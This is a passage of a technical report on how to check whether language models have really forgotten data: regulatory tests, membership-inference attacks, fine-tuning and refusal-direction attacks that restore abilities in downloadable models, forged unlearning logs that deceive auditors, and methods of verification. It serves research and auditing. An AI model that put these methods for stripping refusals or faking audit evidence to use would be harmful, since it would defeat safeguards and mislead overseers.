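The closest thing to a test comes from the European Data Protection Board, which works to keep the application of the GDPR consistent across Europe. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) covers when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. The board accepts that a model's parameters may have "absorbed" personal data, even if nobody designed the model to reveal it. For the model to be anonymous, the likelihood that someone could extract personal data from it, or obtain that data by asking it questions, must be insignificant. Regulators have to consider every means that the developer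 or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

The opinion concerns the anonymity of a whole model, not one person's deletion request. But the same test, applied to that person's data, seems a reasonable standard for erasure. It would have several consequences for the claims in the table:

- Refusals alone would not be enough, because the EDPB says that an assessment should also consider direct access to the model.
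- A model that anyone can download may need tougher testing than one that only employees can use.
- Passing a test against well-known attacks would be evidence of resistance to those attacks only.
- The developer would have to document the tests. If a regulator can't confirm from the documentation that the measures worked, it may find that the developer has failed its duty of accountability.

The EDPB's opinion doesn't mention recognition tests, but a reliable confirmation would probably count as disclosure under it. Under the GDPR, personal data includes any information relating to an identifiable person, and the EDPB wants evidence that no output relates to the people in the training data. If a model's "Yes" is good evidence that a named woman has epilepsy, that output relates to her. The board also lists membership inference among the attacks to test for.

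Regulators also consider how much time, money and extra information an attacker would need to obtain the confirmation. Confirming one suspected illness is therefore a bigger concern than picking a home address out of thousands.

The EDPB notes that data extracted from a model can be personal data even if it is inaccurate. This could be a problem for methods that train a model to give plausible wrong answers. For example, a model that gives a false birthplace for a real woman no longer reveals her real one, but the false one may still be her personal data.

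Matching a retrained model may not satisfy the law either. Hutson and colleagues argue that traces of a person can survive even when a model's behavior is statistically indistinguishable from that of a model trained without the person's data. The traces may be in the hidden layers if only the behavior matches, but if the whole model matches, they must come from other documents, which the developer also has to delete. Hutson and colleagues therefore treat unlearning as a partial remedy, alongside collecting less data. They suggest exact or certified methods for legal requests and lighter filters for everyday use.

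The HIV patients in the hospital example would also need protection from membership inference. *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning*, a 2025 conference paper, reports that a stronger version of the U-LiRA attack could still detect unlearned texts with very high confidence.

### Copyrighted text

Copyright generally protects an author's wording rather than the facts or ideas in a book, so verbatim output is the main concern. A tester should give the model opening lines from many parts of the book, sample several continuations of each, and compare them with the original text. Questions about the plot would not detect verbatim copying. A model retrained without the book may still recite famous lines it learned from reviews, so the tester should compare the amount of text the unlearned model copies with the amount the retrained model copies, rather than with zero.

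A model that picks the true next sentence from four options hasn't reproduced the sentence, because the tester supplied it. Recognition can still suggest that the book was in the training data, which is relevant if the dispute is about the training itself. It can also suggest that the text may still be recoverable from the weights. Tests of the model's output can't settle whether weights that hold a recoverable text count as a copy, which is a question for the courts.

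### Hazardous knowledge in downloadable models

Someone who has downloaded a model can remove its refusals, train it further or read its hidden states, so a claim of forgetting based only on the model's answers to questions gives little assurance. For downloadable models, the most important evidence is how much further training an attacker would need to restore the dangerous ability.

Proud and Fram point out that anyone with enough computing power can train a model from scratch, so no edit to the weights can make recovery impossible. The practical aim is to make recovery as expensive as possible without destroying useful related skills. They require an edited model $\theta$ to satisfy two conditions:

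$$\Delta U(\theta)\le\epsilon\quad\text{and}\quad\max_{a,\,f}\,M_f\big(\text{cast}(a(\theta))\big)\le\tau.$$

The first condition limits the loss of other abilities, $\Delta U$, to $\epsilon$. The second requires the score $M_f$ on the dangerous ability to stay below $\tau$ for the worst combination of attack and format, where $a$ is any attack within a set budget, $f$ is any test format, and "cast" means rounding the weights to the precision used in deployment. A low multiple-choice score before any attack therefore covers only one of many combinations. None of the tested methods satisfied both conditions.

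One experiment shows why a developer has to say which attacks a model resists. Researchers trained three copies of Qwen3-8B to keep refusing even if an attacker deletes the direction in the hidden states that triggers refusals. Under that attack, these copies still refused 89–99.9% of the time, while three copies with ordinary refusal training stopped refusing altogether. But eight steps of fine-tuning could bring the refusal rate of all six copies down to 20% or less.

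For this purpose, the difficulty of recovering the knowledge should be measured in money, data and skill, not in savings relative to a fresh learner. An attacker can also choose the easiest model to start from, so making recovery harder in one model achieves little if another downloadable model already has the same knowledge.

### What an outside auditor can establish

An auditor who can only ask the model questions can refute the first three claims in the table but can't test relearning or hidden states. An auditor with the weights can test both, but also needs the training data or the developer's help to compare the model with a retrained one. Ribero (2026), in *New framework for auditing machine unlearning*, says that auditors often have access to neither the original data nor the model's inner workings. Ribero's method tests for statistically significant evidence that two sets of observations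 come from different distributions. A significant difference between an unlearned model and a suitable reference would count against a claim that they match, but finding none might only mean that the auditor had too few observations.

The audit is harder if the developer may be dishonest. A developer could show the auditor one model and give users another, or stop the unlearning partway. Some researchers have proposed that users plant a hidden trigger in their own data, ask for deletion and check whether the trigger still works. This test exposes a developer who did nothing, but the earlier backdoor experiments showed that a trigger's failure is weak evidence of erasure.

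Even a model's complete weights don't show which data produced them, because different datasets can lead to the same model, as Thudi, Jia and colleagues showed in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021). Training moves the weights in small steps, each based on the average effect of a batch of examples. If a batch without a woman's record has nearly the same average effect as the batch that contained it, the developer can claim to have used the batch without it. The unchanged original model could then pass as one that was never trained on the record. Thudi and colleagues conclude that a developer can make an auditable claim only about the procedure it used, not about the finished model.

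A dishonest developer can also forge a log of the procedure, as the 2024 conference paper *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* describes. According to the summary in *Behavioral Audit of Machine Unlearning Has a Privacy Cost* (Tang, Joshi and Kundu, 2026), the developer uses batches of retained data to mimic the effect of the deleted data and presents a forged record of the weights, data and updates. The attack targets both checks of the model's behavior and checks that replay the training.

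Cryptography can help verify that a developer ran the agreed unlearning program. Tang and colleagues describe systems that run the program inside protected hardware or produce a short mathematical proof that it ran. Such a proof can make it much harder to lie about the computation, but it doesn't show that the program removes knowledge well, or that the developer has no other copy of the data or the original model. A user also needs a way to check that the model answering their questions is the one the proof covers.

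### The privacy cost of an audit

An audit can also expose people who never asked for deletion. Tang and colleagues consider a developer who may carry out only part of the unlearning, and an auditor who follows the rules but wants to learn about other people's data. The auditor sends inputs and receives the model's probabilities, which help detect incomplete unlearning but can also reveal whether another person's record is in the retain set.

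Let $\alpha$ be the chance that the audit passes a dishonest developer and $\alpha'$ the chance that it fails an honest one. The auditor's advantage over guessing about another person's record is $\beta$, which runs from 0 to 1. Leaving out error terms, their theorem says

$$\beta\ge\min(\kappa,1)\,(1-\alpha-\alpha').$$

The factor $\kappa$ is larger when the other person's record and the deleted data affect the model in similar ways. Suppose $\kappa=0.2$, roughly what Tang and colleagues report for the most exposed records when the forget set is at most a tenth of the data. If both error rates are 5%, $\beta$ is at least 0.18, so an auditor who would be right half the time by guessing is right at least 59% of the time. For most records, $\kappa$ is close to zero. The auditor could in principle choose inputs that reveal nothing about the retained records, but would have to know those records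 first.

The proof applies to models with a convex loss, which excludes neural networks. The error terms also grow with some of the same quantities as the leak, so the formula guarantees a leak only if their constants are small enough. The simulations are better evidence. In a simple classifier, the leak for the most exposed records was consistently above the theoretical level, and small neural networks trained on shopping records and CIFAR-10 images showed a similar tension. Nobody has shown how large the effect is in language models.

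The auditor could limit the leak by sending the test to the developer and receiving only a pass or fail result. The auditor would then have to rely on the developer's word or a cryptographic proof that the test had run as agreed.

### Evidence that the developer builds in

Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, propose that the developer build measurable evidence of the change into the model. For each answer $y$ to a question $x$, the developer calculates the gap

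$$G=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t}\Big[\log p_{\text{original}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log p_{\text{unlearned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big],$$

where $|A|$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $y_{<t}$ is the part before token $t$. If the gap is large for the deleted data and near zero for the retained data, the developer can point to the difference as evidence.

GapWiden, one of the method's two stages, trains the unlearned model further until the gap on the deleted answers reaches about 6, which makes a typical token about $e^6\approx 400$ times less likely than before. It also holds the gap near zero on the retained data. Most of the eleven unlearning methods tested already produced a clear gap, so this stage was needed mainly for three of them.

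A wide gap also makes the deletion easier to notice. With gradient ascent, GapWiden raised an attacker's advantage in spotting answers about deleted data from 0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is guessing and 0.5 is perfect. The second stage, GapVeil, hides the gap from users:

1. The original model drafts a reply.
2. The system compares the draft's probability under the original and unlearned models.
3. If the gap is too large, it rejects the draft, blocks the words that carried its content and asks for another.

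With GapVeil, the attacker's advantage was between 0.11 and 0.15 for every method. On TOFU, the average score on retained data rose for most forget-set sizes and models because the original model wrote the replies. On the MUSE news articles, that score fell from 0.569 to 0.380 because deleted and retained articles shared many names and phrases, and the filter rejected good answers.

The larger drawback is that the original model stays in use. The combined system suppresses the deleted content but still contains all of it, which would be hard to reconcile with the EDPB's concern about direct access. Tiwary and colleagues warn that anyone who obtained the weights might be able to use the gap to extract the deleted data, so the method isn't safe for downloadable models. The gap shows only that the developer made certain answers less likely, and an outsider without access to either model has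 to trust the developer's numbers.

### Deleting a fact from a database

Deletion would be easier to check if the model had never stored the fact in its weights. Limited memory language models are trained to look up facts in an external database, so a developer can delete a fact by removing its entry. An auditor can then search the database to check that the entry is gone.

Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, ran 12,228 deletion tests on one of these models, removing each fact along with its listed aliases. With lookup turned off, the model gave the deleted answer 0.11% of the time. With lookup on, it gave the answer 0.7% of the time using its released database, and up to 13.6% using databases they built to make deletion difficult.

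The highest figure came from databases with near-duplicates. For example, a developer might delete the entry for the capital of the United States but miss one that gives Washington, D.C., as the seat of its government. The model then answers correctly from the remaining entry, even though its weights haven't kept the fact.

These percentages understate how much accuracy remained after deletion, because the model answered only about 33–46% of the questions correctly with the database intact. With near-duplicates, accuracy fell from about 33% to 14%, so about two-fifths of the original accuracy remained. With the released database, accuracy fell from about 46% to 1%.

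Raeesi and Roed scored only written answers, so the 0.11% supports a claim about recall. They didn't test whether the model, with lookup turned off, could still pick the deleted answer from a list.
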